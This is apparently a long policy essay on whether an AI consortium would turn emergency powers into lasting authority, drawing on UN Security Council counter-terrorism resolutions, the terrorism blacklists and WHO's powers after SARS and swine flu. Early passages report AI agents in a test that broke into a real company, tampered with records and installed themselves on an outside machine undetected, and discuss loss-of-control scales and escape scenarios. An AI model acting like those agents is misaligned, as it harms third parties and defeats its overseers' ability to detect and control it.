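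No single developer seems to have held a lead for long. In 2026, models from two competing developers completed the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack within weeks of each other. OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including open ones, to match the abilities of its July agents soon. That prediction makes OpenAI's system look less exceptional, but it is consistent with the institute's results.

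A consortium's lead might not be as short. These leads are short because developers compete with each other, and a ban on rival development would remove that competition. Today, if the company with the best tool for repairing a hacked network charges too much or demands access that a customer does not want to give, the customer can often wait a few weeks or months for a competitor to match it. Hospitals under attack could not wait that long, but they might manage with the second-best tool. Under a ban, the second-best tool could fall further behind every year.

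Suppose that the consortium starts level with the best outsiders, who are training at the legal limit, and then each year quadruples the computing power it uses to train a single model (an invented rate). After three years, it would be using 64 times the legal limit for outsiders. Outsiders would still improve as researchers found ways to get more from the same computing power. But the consortium could use those methods too, and an agency like the one in Miotti's draft treaty could lower the limit whenever outsiders came close to building something it considered dangerous.

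Whether only one body could help depends a lot on the exact limit. MAGIC's cap very probably rules out a model like GLM-5.2. Since Miotti's treaty also covers possession, a company in Hugging Face's position might have to choose between breaking the law and asking the consortium for help. MacAskill's much higher limit would probably have left GLM-5.2 legal. His project would not be the only body able to help defend a network unless attacks became too advanced for models below that limit.

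But the ban would also weaken most attackers, which is a good reason to doubt the second step even under the strict limit. If criminals and hostile states could train only below the cap, a hospital's defenders could have tools as good as theirs. The consortium would have much better tools, but defenders might not need them. Exclusive capability would be decisive mainly when the attacker had something above the cap, because a state had cheated, thieves had taken the consortium's weights, or the consortium's own system had escaped. The last two would be failures by the consortium itself. Still, a defender may need better AI than the attacker has, even against an attacker below the cap, because the attacker has to find only one weakness and the defender has to protect everything.

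Whether a cyber defence requires the power to compel others depends largely on whose machines are involved. Hugging Face could repair its own systems as it liked, and its advice that users replace their access tokens was not binding. But the agents had also set themselves up on a machine rented by a customer of Modal, an unrelated cloud company, and Hugging Face had no power to clean that machine. Everyone concerned had good reason to cooperate. If the owner of such a machine refused, the victim would need a court or a government to act, and either could do so without controlling the best AI in the world.

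Covino and colleagues want a federal strategy that gives public agencies, contractors and operators of critical infrastructure access, before an attack, to the most capable models for cyber defence and the secure computing power to run them. They also propose an exchange through which model developers and cloud companies would detect and disrupt hostile agents together. A consortium could make similar arrangements with its members. A power company that already had the tools and trained staff would have much less need to let the consortium into its network during an attack.

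A defender would still be dependent on the consortium if the consortium ran the model and could cut off access at any time. When one company's safety filter is too strict, customers can go elsewhere, but a sole supplier's filter would determine which defences were possible, even if nobody issued an order. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own infrastructure before an attack. MAGIC's isolation would prevent them from doing this with its models.

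### Pandemics and the time a design saves

The most obvious use of a consortium's AI in a pandemic would be designing vaccines and drugs. COVID-19 suggests how much time that might save. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus on 11 January 2020, and the American company Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled the design of their vaccine two days later. The first volunteer received a dose on 16 March, and the final trial, with about 30,000 people, began on 27 July. The US Food and Drug Administration authorised the vaccine on 18 December.

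| Stage of the Moderna vaccine | Days |
|---|---|
| From published sequence to design | 2 |
| From design to first volunteer | 63 |
| From first volunteer to final trial | 133 |
| From final trial to US authorisation | 144 |
| Total | 342 |

An AI system that designed the same vaccine instantly would have saved two days out of 342. Most of the rest went on making doses, testing them on people and checking the results. AI might shorten some of this work, for example by picking candidates that are less likely to fail or by planning production better. It seems much less likely to shorten the wait to find out whether vaccinated people fall ill less often than unvaccinated people. Regulators could decide not to wait, but they would have to judge whether the risk was acceptable.

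COVID-19 was also a favourable case for human vaccine designers, who had studied related coronaviruses for years and already knew which part of the virus to target and how to stabilise it. They might need months to design a vaccine against an unfamiliar pathogen, or one engineered to defeat existing vaccines, and they might never succeed. A consortium's AI could then be the only route to a vaccine, but the consortium would not own the factories and clinics. Distribution of COVID-19 vaccines remained slow after the first authorisations, and people in many poor countries were still waiting for doses long after people in rich ones had received theirs.

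Moderna also had competitors. The same American regulator had authorised a vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech a week earlier, and other developers followed. As in cybersecurity, competition kept the lead short. A consortium's ban would reduce competition less here than in cybersecurity, because a model that designs proteins might well count as one of the narrow systems that MAGIC would leave legal. Vaccine companies would also keep their laboratories and human scientists. The second step therefore looks weaker for a pandemic than for a cyberattack, unless general AI becomes far better at biology than any specialised system.

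Governments already know how to give most of the orders that matter in a pandemic, such as closing borders, requiring quarantine and controlling exports. The World Health Organization mostly makes recommendations. A consortium could supply a medical design without any of these powers. It could attach conditions to the design, as with the patch in the earlier example, but it could not take back a working design once it had handed it over, because government laboratories could keep using it and manufacturers could copy it. A power company that needs the consortium's systems to monitor its network every day is in a much weaker position than a government that already has the design, so the consortium is more likely to gain lasting power from cyber defence than from medicine.

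A rapidly changing pathogen could narrow that difference. If the vaccine had to be redesigned every few months, and only the consortium could do it in time, governments would again need a continuing service. They would have a strong reason to train their own scientists in the meantime, but that might not help if the ban kept them from using the necessary AI.

### The case for a central capacity

Existing institutions may not be able to handle all this. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research organisation RAND by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), finds that governments have no common framework for analysing or responding to a loss of control. Nobody has set clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Detection relies on developers' own testing and monitoring, with few independent checks.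 Containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. The July attack, a year later, supported much of this. The developer did not detect its own agents, and Australia's experience suggests that a government could have waited weeks to hear about something worse.

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, found a similar lack of preparation. Their organisation, the Institute for Security and Technology, ran two exercises in which participants responded to an imagined incident. The exercises revealed a gap in knowledge about what a loss of control would mean. The paper proposes warning levels from 0, normal operation, to 5, at which corrective measures no longer work and AI is causing large-scale harm.

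Applying the scale to the July attack shows how hard it is to write a trigger. Level 1 covers warning signs that appear only in research or controlled tests, and OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test. But level 4 includes strategic concealment and measurable harm, and the agents had tampered with records and broken into a real company. A consortium that gained powers at level 4 would have a reason to stress the harm, while a developer that wanted to avoid a shutdown would stress the test. The scale would make a poor legal trigger, but Tkeshelashvili and colleagues designed it for monitoring risk.

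Supporters of a consortium could fairly argue that one prepared body would do better than this. It could agree on thresholds before an incident, run drills with its members and keep a team ready to help. With no competitor to beat to a release date, it would avoid one of the pressures that reportedly led OpenAI's managers to hurry their tests. Member states might also demand more information from a body they owned than they can now get from a private company. These arguments are plausible, but public bodies also hide embarrassing mistakes, and a government determined to have the strongest AI could set its own deadlines.

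Most of what Somani and colleagues recommend does not require a monopoly on frontier AI, and a central agency could do much of it without building frontier models. They want governments and developers to agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. They suggest that governments consider mandatory incident reporting, protect whistleblowers and track large computing resources, while developers set clear rules for escalation and practise them. They also call for better coordination between countries.

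Such an agency would still need to borrow advanced AI for some tasks, especially finding hidden copies of a hostile system. If there were several developers, the agency could ask two of them to search independently, then compare their answers before advising governments to keep a shutdown in place. Nobody equally capable could check the answer of a single consortium.

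## The Security Council after 11 September 2001: Resolution 1373 and the terrorism blacklists

If a consortium needed access to networks in a hundred countries, its quickest legal route would probably be a Chapter VII resolution of the UN Security Council, since getting each country's parliament to agree would take too long. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Council took two new powers under that chapter. It began to write general laws for all states, starting with Resolution 1373, and it turned a sanctions list aimed at Afghanistan into a worldwide blacklist of terror suspects. It still holds both powers, but many of the people on the blacklist can now ask an independent official to review their case.

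The Council had no technology that governments lacked, so any lesson its history offers for an AI consortium is an inference. It is a useful precedent because it took both powers within months of each other, and more than 20 years of records show what became of them.

### Chapter VII before 2001

The Council has 15 members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members and can veto a resolution. The General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. To use Chapter VII, the Council must first determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then order measures short of force, such as an embargo, or authorise force. Member states have agreed to carry out these decisions even where they conflict with another treaty.

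The Charter doesn't define a threat to the peace, so in practice the Council can declare one whenever nine members vote for it and no permanent member vetoes it. *Taking Stock* (Musmeci 2023) describes how the Council stretched the term from wars between states to terrorism and, in 2014, to an Ebola outbreak. For COVID-19, however, the Council said only that the pandemic was "likely to endanger" peace, and a dispute between the United States and China delayed even that statement until July 2020. A consortium that asked for Chapter VII authority during a pandemic might get it within weeks or not at all.

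Because of Cold War vetoes, the Council rarely used its enforcement powers under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. Galloway's *Anti-Terrorism Resolutions* quotes a count of only 24 resolutions that cited or used these powers in the Council's first 44 years, and that many every year by 1993. The Council created war crimes tribunals, administered territories and settled a border. But Marschik's *The Security Council as World Legislator* (2005) points out that all of these actions still concerned particular conflicts in particular places.

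### A law for every state in 17 days

The Council adopted Resolution 1373 unanimously on 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks. The United States wrote the text. Musmeci notes that the Council held no open debate beforehand, so the great majority of states had no chance to object before the resolution bound them.

Its main duties require every state to:

- make it a crime to provide or collect money for terrorist acts;
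- freeze the assets of people who commit, attempt or facilitate such acts;
- refuse terrorists a safe haven and stop them from crossing its borders;
- bring terrorists to justice and help other states to investigate them.

Ordinary sanctions apply to a specific target until it meets a demand, such as an embargo on a government until it withdraws its troops. Resolution 1373 has no such target, applies everywhere, and has no end date. Talmon (2005), in *The Security Council as World Legislature*, reasons that even such a resolution should in principle last only until it has achieved its purpose, but adds that the fight against terrorism has no end in sight. Costa Rica's delegate told the General Assembly that the Council had, for the first time, legislated for the rest of the world.

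The resolution also doesn't define terrorism, so each government could decide whom the new laws covered. The UN was still discussing the question in October 2025, when the Council's counter-terrorism staff helped to convene a meeting on the definition of terrorist acts, according to Security Council Report's *Counter-Terrorism* (2025).

Much of the content of Resolution 1373 came from a 1999 treaty against the financing of terrorism, which only four states had joined by September 2001. The United States, the resolution's leading sponsor, was not one of them. *The Security Council Starts Legislating* (Szasz, 2002) records that the United States had not sent the treaty to the Senate when the Council adopted the resolution, and joined only in June 2002. The resolution imposed the treaty's central duties but left out parts that protected people, including a description of the acts the treaty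 covers and a guarantee of fair treatment for anyone in custody.

The Council created the Counter-Terrorism Committee, made up of all 15 Council members, to monitor compliance, and gave states 90 days to report on what they had done. The committee had no power to punish anyone. Even so, its first chairman, the British ambassador Sir Jeremy Greenstock, found that states came to its meetings with practical questions rather than complaints. Musmeci attributes the lack of protest to the absence of consultation and the strength of feeling after the attacks. These two explanations are hard to separate, because a government that had not been consulted might still have agreed.

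### Whether the Council had the right to legislate

The international lawyer Matthew Happold argued in 2003 that the Council had exceeded its powers. In his view, Chapter VII allows it to respond to a particular situation, but not to make general rules that apply indefinitely. He also reads the Charter as a constitution that gives each UN body its own job. The General Assembly, where every state has a vote, comes closest to a parliament, and even it can usually only make recommendations. In 1995 the UN's war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had stated that the UN had no legislature in the technical sense.

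Happold's argument is partly about consent. As Marschik explains, a state can normally avoid a new rule by refusing to sign a treaty or by objecting persistently while a custom forms. When the Council legislates, states that are not on it lose both options, elected members can be outvoted, and only the five permanent members have a veto.

Talmon, by contrast, thinks the Council must be able to deal with abstract threats as well as specific ones, as long as its measures have a genuine link to keeping the peace. The Charter gives this view some support, because its list of measures short of force only gives examples. Szasz welcomed the new practice because he thought treaty-making had become too slow for urgent problems.

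The financing treaty suggests that Szasz had a point, because it had been open for signature since January 2000 and still had almost no parties. If governments needed to cut off al-Qaeda's money within weeks, Chapter VII was very probably the only way to bind all of them in time. A consortium could make the same argument, perhaps correctly, about a cyberattack.

But while the need for speed explains why the Council acted without a treaty, it does not explain why the Council set no end date. It could have imposed the same duties for three years and used the time to persuade states to join the treaty. Musmeci counts 188 states that have now joined, and he attributes this to the resolution. The legal gap that justified the emergency measure has therefore mostly closed, at least for terrorist financing, but the measure is still in force.

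No court has settled the dispute, and none is likely to. Galloway explains that neither a state nor an individual can simply ask the International Court of Justice to review a resolution. The General Assembly can request the Court's opinion, but the opinion would not be binding. Governments have obeyed Resolution 1373 for 25 years, so its legality matters less and less in practice.

Wang (2025), in *“Legislative Power” of the United Nations Security Council*, argues that this record has not given the Council a general power to legislate. In Wang's view, the Council has largely avoided legislative resolutions over the past decade, and changes in world politics have made it impossible to expand this power. Wang discusses two rival drafts on weapons in outer space that failed in 2024. Russia vetoed the draft from the United States and Japan, and Russia's own draft did not get enough votes. Wang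 still considers the existing laws binding, because the Council made them by misusing a power it does have, and in Wang's view this misuse does not make them void.

Musmeci agrees with Happold that the Charter did not originally allow the Council to legislate, but he counts four more legislative resolutions between 2014 and 2019, all against terrorism, and finds that states widely welcomed them. Under the law of treaties, how parties apply a treaty can affect how lawyers should interpret it, so he thinks these resolutions help to show what the Charter now permits. His account conflicts less with Wang's than it seems to, because at least two of the four resolutions date from 2014, before most of Wang's quiet decade.

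If Musmeci is right, an emergency power can become more lawful as well as easier to claim each time states accept it. But he also finds that states are less willing to let the Council legislate on subjects other than terrorism. So states that accept a consortium's access to networks during a cyberattack might not accept similar powers during a pandemic.

### From exception to practice

The Council legislated again in April 2004 with Resolution 1540, which requires every state to prohibit private groups from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and to control its borders and exports. This time the Council held an open debate first, and many states objected. India complained that the Council was increasingly assuming legislative powers on behalf of other states. Indonesia and Iran argued that the Charter gave it no such authority, and Nepal argued that it was creating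 something close to a treaty by decree.

Other governments had the same doubts but gave way because the threat seemed urgent. Switzerland and Singapore preferred a treaty in principle, and the Philippines and Algeria described the resolution as exceptional. Egypt wanted any measure to last only until states agreed a treaty. Kreuder-Sonnen writes in E-International Relations that supporters of the resolution dismissed such concerns as "legal niceties". All 15 members then voted for it, including Pakistan, which had been among its sharpest critics.

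The objectors won two concessions. The United States promised that Resolution 1540 would not force any state to join a treaty, and the resolution limited its monitoring committee to two years at most. But Egypt's idea of a temporary law was not adopted, and the duties on states had no end date. States have since concluded treaties on parts of the subject, such as nuclear terrorism, but none has replaced the resolution.

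In 2014, the Council turned to people who travel abroad to join groups such as Islamic State. Resolution 2178 obliges states to prosecute anyone who travels, or tries to travel, for terrorist purposes. According to Musmeci, no treaty or general rule of international law covered foreign fighters, so the Council was creating new duties. Resolution 1373 had at least borrowed from a treaty that states had negotiated.

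### Renewing the staff and keeping the law

In March 2004 the Council also created the Counter-Terrorism Committee Executive Directorate (CTED), a group of experts in New York who visit countries and assess how well they carry out Resolution 1373. Both CTED and the committee that monitors Resolution 1540 have always had end dates, which the Council has extended every time.

| CTED: resolution | Mandate until | 1540 Committee: resolution | Mandate until |
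|---|---|---|---|
| 1535 (2004), creation | December 2007 | 1540 (2004), creation | April 2006 |
| 1787 (2007) | March 2008 | 1673 (2006) | April 2008 |
| 1805 (2008) | December 2010 | 1810 (2008) | April 2011 |
| 1963 (2010) | December 2013 | 1977 (2011) | April 2021 |
| 2129 (2013) | December 2017 | 2572 (2021) | February 2022 |
| 2395 (2017) | December 2021 | 2622 (2022) | November 2022 |
| 2617 (2021) | December 2025 | 2663 (2022) | November 2032 |
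| 2810 (2025) | January 2029 | | |

The 1540 Committee's first mandate was for two years, and its current one is for ten. The Council granted two short extensions in 2021 and 2022 to give members time to finish a review that the pandemic had delayed, then returned to a ten-year mandate.

CTED's latest renewal shows how little a deadline can threaten a body that everyone is used to. The United States, which drafts the Council's counter-terrorism resolutions, proposed a mandate until March 2028. The other 14 members wanted the usual four years. On 15 December 2025, 13 of them formally objected to the American draft, and Pakistan later backed them. The Council settled on an end date of 5 January 2029 and adopted the resolution unanimously on 29 December, two days before the old mandate expired. According to Security Council Report, the length was the only contentious issue, and members had apparently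 agreed from the start to leave CTED's tasks unchanged.

They did so without much public evidence about whether CTED works. In The Global Observatory's *CTED's Mandate Renewal* (2025), Naureen Chowdhury Fink, who used to work at CTED, writes that the Council asked in 2021 for a review of how effective CTED's visits and recommendations were. Four years later, neither the public nor most UN members had seen it. CTED finishes some country reports long after the visit, if at all, and it is often unclear whether anybody acts on them. Fink still sees value in the work, especially for countries with weak counter-terrorism agencies.

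CTED's tasks have grown along with the law. Fink counts more than 40 further counter-terrorism resolutions since 2001, on subjects from aviation security to organised crime, and each can give CTED more to assess. CTED's director told the Council that it visited Austria, Cameroon, Chad, Hungary, Malta, Norway and Somalia in 2025, according to the United Nations' *Terrorists’ Use of Emerging Technologies Poses Evolving Threat to International Peace, Stability* (2026).

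An emergency body can grow like this and become permanent while remaining rather weak. CTED can visit a state only with that state's agreement, and the state can ignore its advice. Fink thinks the consensus behind the Council's counter-terrorism work broke down in 2021 and sees little interest among states in using the committee actively.

The end dates also apply only to the monitors. If the Council had failed to agree in December 2025, CTED would have closed, but every duty in Resolution 1373 would have remained. Ending those duties would take a new resolution, which any permanent member could veto. Similarly, a sunset clause on a consortium's crisis team would do little good if the team's right to enter networks had no end date, because the members could disband the team and leave the right in place for the next one.

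### What governments did with Resolution 1373 at home

India passed its Prevention of Terrorism Act in 2002. The home minister, L. K. Advani, told Parliament that Resolution 1373 had made passing the act a duty to the international community. A retired general mistakenly wrote that the UN required states to pass anti-terrorism laws within 90 days, so the act need not become a big political issue. The deadline was for reporting to the committee. Even an opponent of the bill accepted that international law required it.

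Galloway reports that in 2004 an unofficial tribunal led by a former law minister found that the authorities had used the act arbitrarily, discriminated against religious minorities and lower-caste communities, and detained people unlawfully. When Parliament debated repeal, some members worried that it would violate Resolution 1373, and one claimed that the UN had endorsed the act.

India's reports implied that the resolution required its laws. The UN had not required them, but its committee did not question such descriptions. Greenstock had explained that checking whether states respected human rights was outside the committee's mandate.

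The resolution was only part of the reason for the act. India's Law Commission had already drafted a similar bill in 2000, but Resolution 1373 gave the government a powerful new argument that was awkward to oppose. Only two years later, India was protesting at the UN against the Council's legislative powers.

Parliament repealed the act in 2004 but moved many of its provisions into an older law, which it strengthened in 2008 after the attacks on Mumbai. The preamble to that law now cites Resolution 1373. The emergency therefore changed both international and Indian law, and if the Council later repealed the resolution, the Indian provisions would not automatically lapse.

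In Britain, ministers used the resolution to avoid Parliament, implementing it through an executive order that let the Treasury freeze the assets of anyone it reasonably suspected of involvement in terrorism. The UK Supreme Court quashed the order in *HM Treasury v Ahmed* (2010). It held that ministers needed Parliament's approval to freeze assets on suspicion alone, because this went further than the resolution, which covers people who commit or facilitate terrorist acts. Parliament restored the freezes within about two weeks.

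Later resolutions added language on human rights, and CTED now discusses them with governments, but critics consider this inadequate. Kimari, Alexion and Homstad (2026), in *What's Next After UN Counterterrorism Review Failed to Deliver Reform*, conclude that the latest review of the UN's wider counter-terrorism strategy again left these protections weak. The General Assembly, where every state has a vote, is responsible for that strategy, so the Council's small size cannot be the only obstacle to reform.

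If a consortium obtained a similar resolution, some governments would probably use it in the same way. A government that already wanted to monitor its citizens' computers could say the consortium required the monitoring for everyone's safety. Even if the consortium had never asked for it, correcting the claim would mean publicly contradicting one of its own members.

### The blacklists

The blacklists began before the attacks. In October 1999, Resolution 1267 imposed sanctions on the Taliban for refusing to hand over Osama bin Laden, whom the United States had charged over the bombing of two of its embassies. In December 2000 the Council extended the asset freeze to bin Laden and his associates for 12 months. Resolution 1390 of January 2002 then removed the time limit and the link to Afghanistan. It provided for the Council to review the measures after a year and either let them continue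 or improve them, but did not mention ending them.

A committee of all 15 Council members ran the list. If a government proposed a name and no member objected, every state had to freeze the person's assets and refuse them entry. The person had no hearing and usually learned little about the reasons. To get off the list, they had to persuade a government to take up their case, and then all 15 members had to agree. This gave each member a reverse veto, the power to keep someone on the list indefinitely.

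People under these sanctions could not use a bank account, or even pay for food without an exemption. Kreuder-Sonnen recalls that in 2009 a Canadian court compared a listed man's situation to Kafka's novel *The Trial*, in which the authorities prosecute a man without telling him why.

### Kadi's case

Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman with assets in Europe, was added to the list in October 2001. He could not sue the Security Council, since no court has jurisdiction over it. But he could challenge the regulation that the European Union had passed to carry out the sanctions.

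Kadi lost at first. In 2005 the EU's lower court ruled that reviewing the regulation would mean reviewing the Security Council's decision, which it could do only for breaches of the most basic norms of international law. In September 2008 the European Court of Justice overturned that ruling. It held that the EU has its own legal order, so its judges can review an EU law even when that law implements a UN resolution. It also found that Kadi's rights to be heard and to an effective remedy were "patently not respected". The court left the freeze in place for three months so that the EU could correct its procedure.

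The European Commission sent Kadi a short summary of the reasons, considered his reply and kept his assets frozen. He sued again and won in 2010. The Security Council's committee removed him from its list in October 2012, after 11 years. In July 2013 the Court of Justice upheld his second victory, finding that none of the allegations justified the EU's measures, because each was either too vague or unsupported by evidence.

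After the judgments, an EU country would violate EU law by keeping Kadi's assets frozen and the UN Charter by releasing them. If other courts ruled the same way, banks in some of the world's largest financial centres might stop applying the list. Galloway notes that the judges in the 2008 case considered whether the UN's own procedure protected listed people well enough, which suggested that they might defer to a better one. The Council therefore had a good reason to improve its procedure.

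Pressure also came from outside the courts. Kreuder-Sonnen describes a coalition that began with a few human rights groups and grew to include sympathetic governments, many international lawyers and the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe. According to Galloway, some governments also hesitated to propose new names, which made the list less useful to its supporters.

A consortium might be harder to check in this way. The blacklist worked only if states and banks carried it out, and people could challenge each state's implementing law in court. A consortium with a direct connection to a power grid could act without any new law. A national court could still order the grid operator to cut the connection, but only if the grid could run without it.

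### What the Ombudsperson can and cannot do

The Council made concessions slowly. In 2006 it set up an office to which listed people could send their own requests, but the office only passed them on to governments. In December 2009, 15 months after Kadi's first victory, it created an Ombudsperson, an independent official who gathers information about a case, speaks to the listed person and reports to the committee.

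At first the Ombudsperson could only set out the arguments, and removal still needed the agreement of all 15 members. The Council made a larger concession in June 2011 with Resolution 1989. If the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the person now comes off the list after 60 days unless all 15 members agree to keep them on. A single member can therefore no longer prevent removal in the committee by withholding agreement.

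As an exception, if the committee cannot agree, any member can send the case to the Security Council, and the sanctions continue until the Council decides. A permanent member could probably veto the removal there. In the early years no member used this route, perhaps because it would have had to defend its position openly. Most petitions the Ombudsperson has completed have ended in removal.

| | In 2002 | After the reforms |
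|---|---|---|
| Adding a name | No member of the committee objects | Unchanged, still without a hearing |
| Reasons | Often little or nothing | A public summary |
| Request for removal | Through a government | Directly to the Ombudsperson |
| If committee members disagree about removal | The person stays on the list | The person comes off, if the Ombudsperson recommends it and no member goes to the Council |
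| End date of the sanctions | None | None |

The Ombudsperson is not a judge, and governments can refuse to share secret evidence with the office. The listed person may never see the most important material. The EU's courts found in 2010 and again in 2013 that the UN's procedure still fell short of effective judicial protection. The office was vacant for almost a year in 2017 and 2018, and nobody could complete new cases during that time. Its mandate expires in June 2027 unless the Council renews it, while the asset freezes have no end date. If the Council became deadlocked, listed people would remain under sanctions without this remedy.

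The reforms do not cover everyone either. In 2011 the Council moved the Taliban to a separate list, which has no Ombudsperson. The Taliban have governed Afghanistan since 2021, but in February 2026 the Council renewed the sanctions monitoring team for a year and decided that all states would continue to apply the sanctions. The United Nations' *Security Council Authorizes 12-Month Extension of Monitoring Team Supporting Taliban Sanctions Committee* (2026) reports that China wants the Council to consider adjusting them. The Ombudsperson also cannot help people whose own government has frozen their assets under Resolution 1373, because each state keeps its own list for that.

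### The same backers, and different results

The United States and most of the other permanent members wanted to keep both powers. Opponents of the Council's legislation got a debate, some assurances and time limits on a committee, whereas opponents of the blacklist got stated reasons for listings, a reviewer and a new default rule. Support from powerful states cannot explain this difference, since they supported both powers. Kreuder-Sonnen's explanation is that critics of the blacklist could argue more convincingly that it did excessive harm.

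Unlike India and Pakistan in 2004, Kadi also had a court that would hear him and whose judgments governments had to obey. This may have mattered as much as the quality of the arguments. It is difficult to tell from these two cases, because the blacklist harmed identifiable people who could sue, while the legislation mainly restricted the freedom of states.

Even the successful campaign only changed how the Council used its power, and the Council can still order every country to freeze a person's assets without a hearing. If a consortium's emergency powers followed the same course, a company or a citizen might, perhaps after a decade, win the right to contest an intrusion into their systems, but the consortium would keep its right to intrude.

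## The World Health Organization after SARS and swine flu

The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, got its emergency powers largely because governments needed what it knew about a new disease, whereas the Security Council got its new powers because its strongest members wanted it to have them. This makes WHO the nearest precedent for an AI consortium, whose authority would also rest on technical knowledge. During the SARS outbreak of 2003, WHO warned travellers away from whole regions and publicly criticised China, without clear legal authority for either. Its members then made most of these powers permanent. But WHO still can't order a state to do anything, and it makes no vaccines or drugs, so governments can ignore it or leave.

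### What WHO did during SARS

SARS, a new and often severe form of pneumonia, appeared when WHO was working under the International Health Regulations of 1969, which by then required states to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. Kreuder-Sonnen writes that WHO could publish only information that the affected state had approved, so a government could in effect veto a warning about an outbreak on its own territory.

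SARS emerged in southern China in November 2002. Some of the first news reached WHO through unofficial channels, including ProMED, an email network for disease specialists, where someone asked on 10 February 2003 about deaths in Guangzhou. China confirmed an outbreak the next day. WHO issued a global alert on 12 March and declared the disease a worldwide health threat three days later. On 2 April it published the warning about Hong Kong and Guangdong that China objected to, and over the following weeks it extended its warnings to ten areas in Canada, China, Hong Kong and Taiwan. It added Toronto on 23 April and removed it a week later, after Canada protested.

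WHO also contradicted China in public. In mid-April its experts said that Beijing might have 100 to 200 cases, when the government admitted to 37. On 20 April China raised the figure to more than 300 and dismissed its health minister and the mayor of Beijing. China was also under pressure from a retired military surgeon, who had already told foreign journalists about hidden cases.

Kreuder-Sonnen finds no sign that any member state helped to plan or authorise these measures. He cites a Washington Post report that compared WHO to a passenger who takes command of a full lifeboat without a vote, while nobody else on board dares to be the first to defy him. WHO met less resistance because most powerful states lost nothing from the measures and gained better protection from the disease, while China and Canada lost visitors and some control over what the world heard about them.

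By July 2003 the outbreak was over, having infected 8,096 people and killed 774. Most governments considered WHO's response a success, but SARS was also unusually easy to contain. Patients mostly spread it after they had become visibly ill, so hospitals could stop it by isolating them. The outbreak therefore made WHO's new methods look more effective than they might be against influenza, which people can spread before they feel sick.

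### How the exception became law

The World Health Assembly, in which every WHO member has a vote, endorsed the use of unofficial reports in May 2003, during the SARS outbreak. Talks on replacing the 1969 Regulations had dragged on for years before SARS. Kreuder-Sonnen writes that after SARS, WHO could point to a real danger and its own success against it, and that all the members came to agree, some reluctantly. The Assembly adopted new Regulations in May 2005, and they took effect in June 2007.

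| | 1969 Regulations | During SARS | 2005 Regulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseases covered | Three by 2003 | A new disease | Any serious illness, whatever its origin |
| Sources WHO may use | Mainly official reports | Unofficial reports too | Unofficial reports too |
| Can the affected state stop a warning? | Yes, in effect | WHO went ahead without its consent | No |
| Travel advice | No emergency power to issue it | Directly to travellers | To states, but in public |
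| Time limit on the advice | None | None | Three months, unless extended |

Heath (2016), in *Global Emergency Power in the Age of Ebola*, interprets the rule that WHO must address its advice to states as a modest attempt by members to roll back what WHO had done during SARS. The rule makes little practical difference, because WHO publishes the advice. If WHO recommends that states refuse entry to people from an area, travellers will know to avoid that area too.

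Under the 2005 Regulations, the Director-General, who heads WHO's staff, can declare an international health emergency when an extraordinary event could spread disease to other states and may require a coordinated response. The Director-General consults the affected state but can declare an emergency over its objection.

An Emergency Committee advises the Director-General on whether to declare an emergency, when to end it and what to recommend. The Director-General chooses the committee's members from a list of experts, to which each state can have one person added. The affected state may present its case to the committee but can't delay the meeting or control the outcome. WHO publishes the committee's views alongside the decision, so a Director-General who disagrees with the committee has to do so openly.

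When Heath wrote, the Director-General and the emergency committee had always agreed in public. In July 2022, however, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the Director-General since 2017, declared an emergency over mpox although nine committee members opposed it and six supported it. In May 2026 he declared one over Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda before convening the committee. allAfrica's *DRC-Uganda Ebola Emergency Followed IHR Procedures* quotes him telling the Assembly that no Director-General had done this before. He had consulted both countries' health ministers, and there was a good case for haste because this strain of Ebola had no approved vaccine or treatment. Even so, he has now twice declared an emergency without the backing of the committee, which is the main check on such declarations.

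After declaring an emergency, the Director-General must issue at least one non-binding "temporary recommendation", for example on quarantine, vaccination or screening at borders. A state that goes further than WHO recommends is supposed to report its measures, justify them and review them within three months, but WHO cannot punish a state that doesn't. During an Ebola outbreak in 2019, the committee's chair could only urge governments not to use the declaration as an excuse for travel or trade restrictions, as allAfrica's *Ebola Outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo* reports. In January 2020 WHO advised against restricting travel because of COVID-19, and the United States barred most foreign travellers from China the next day.

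The Director-General also ends the emergency, again after hearing the committee. Unlike the duties in Resolution 1373, temporary recommendations lapse after three months unless the Director-General extends them. Heath gives two years as the outer limit, but WHO declared an emergency over polio in May 2014 and was still renewing its recommendations in 2025. Advice that lasts more than ten years does much less harm than an order would, because a state that finds it out of date can stop following it.

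### Swine flu and the contracts that activated themselves

In April 2009 a new influenza virus, soon known as swine flu, spread from Mexico and the United States. Margaret Chan, then Director-General, declared the first emergency under the new Regulations that month. On 11 June she separately declared a pandemic under WHO's pandemic plan, which set out six phases of alert and recommended measures for each. Heath points out that nobody had designed the plan for use with the emergency powers. The plan nevertheless made the response look like the automatic application of rules that experts had agreed beforehand.

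Those experts had been thinking mainly of bird flu and expected a pandemic to be deadly. Swine flu was mild for most people, but it had spread widely enough for the highest phase, so WHO kept moving up the scale. Meanwhile, it quietly removed references to severity from its pandemic documents and deleted a line on its website that associated pandemics with enormous numbers of deaths. WHO officials then had to explain that the world was facing a moderate pandemic.

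By then, declaring a pandemic had financial consequences. Heath describes British supply contracts with vaccine makers, some with no break clause, that took effect automatically when WHO made its declaration. France ordered 94 million doses and vaccinated fewer than one in ten of its people. WHO's declaration was non-binding, but the governments had given it a binding effect by tying their own spending to it, probably because they feared they would otherwise have to wait for vaccine.

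A consortium could gain power in the same way. Suppose a power company wants to avoid negotiating during an attack, so it signs a contract that lets the consortium into its network whenever the consortium declares a severe cyberattack. The consortium would then decide when its own right of entry began, even if its charter gave it no emergency powers. And if its engineers had written the criteria for a declaration with one kind of attack in mind, a widespread but fairly harmless attack might meet them.

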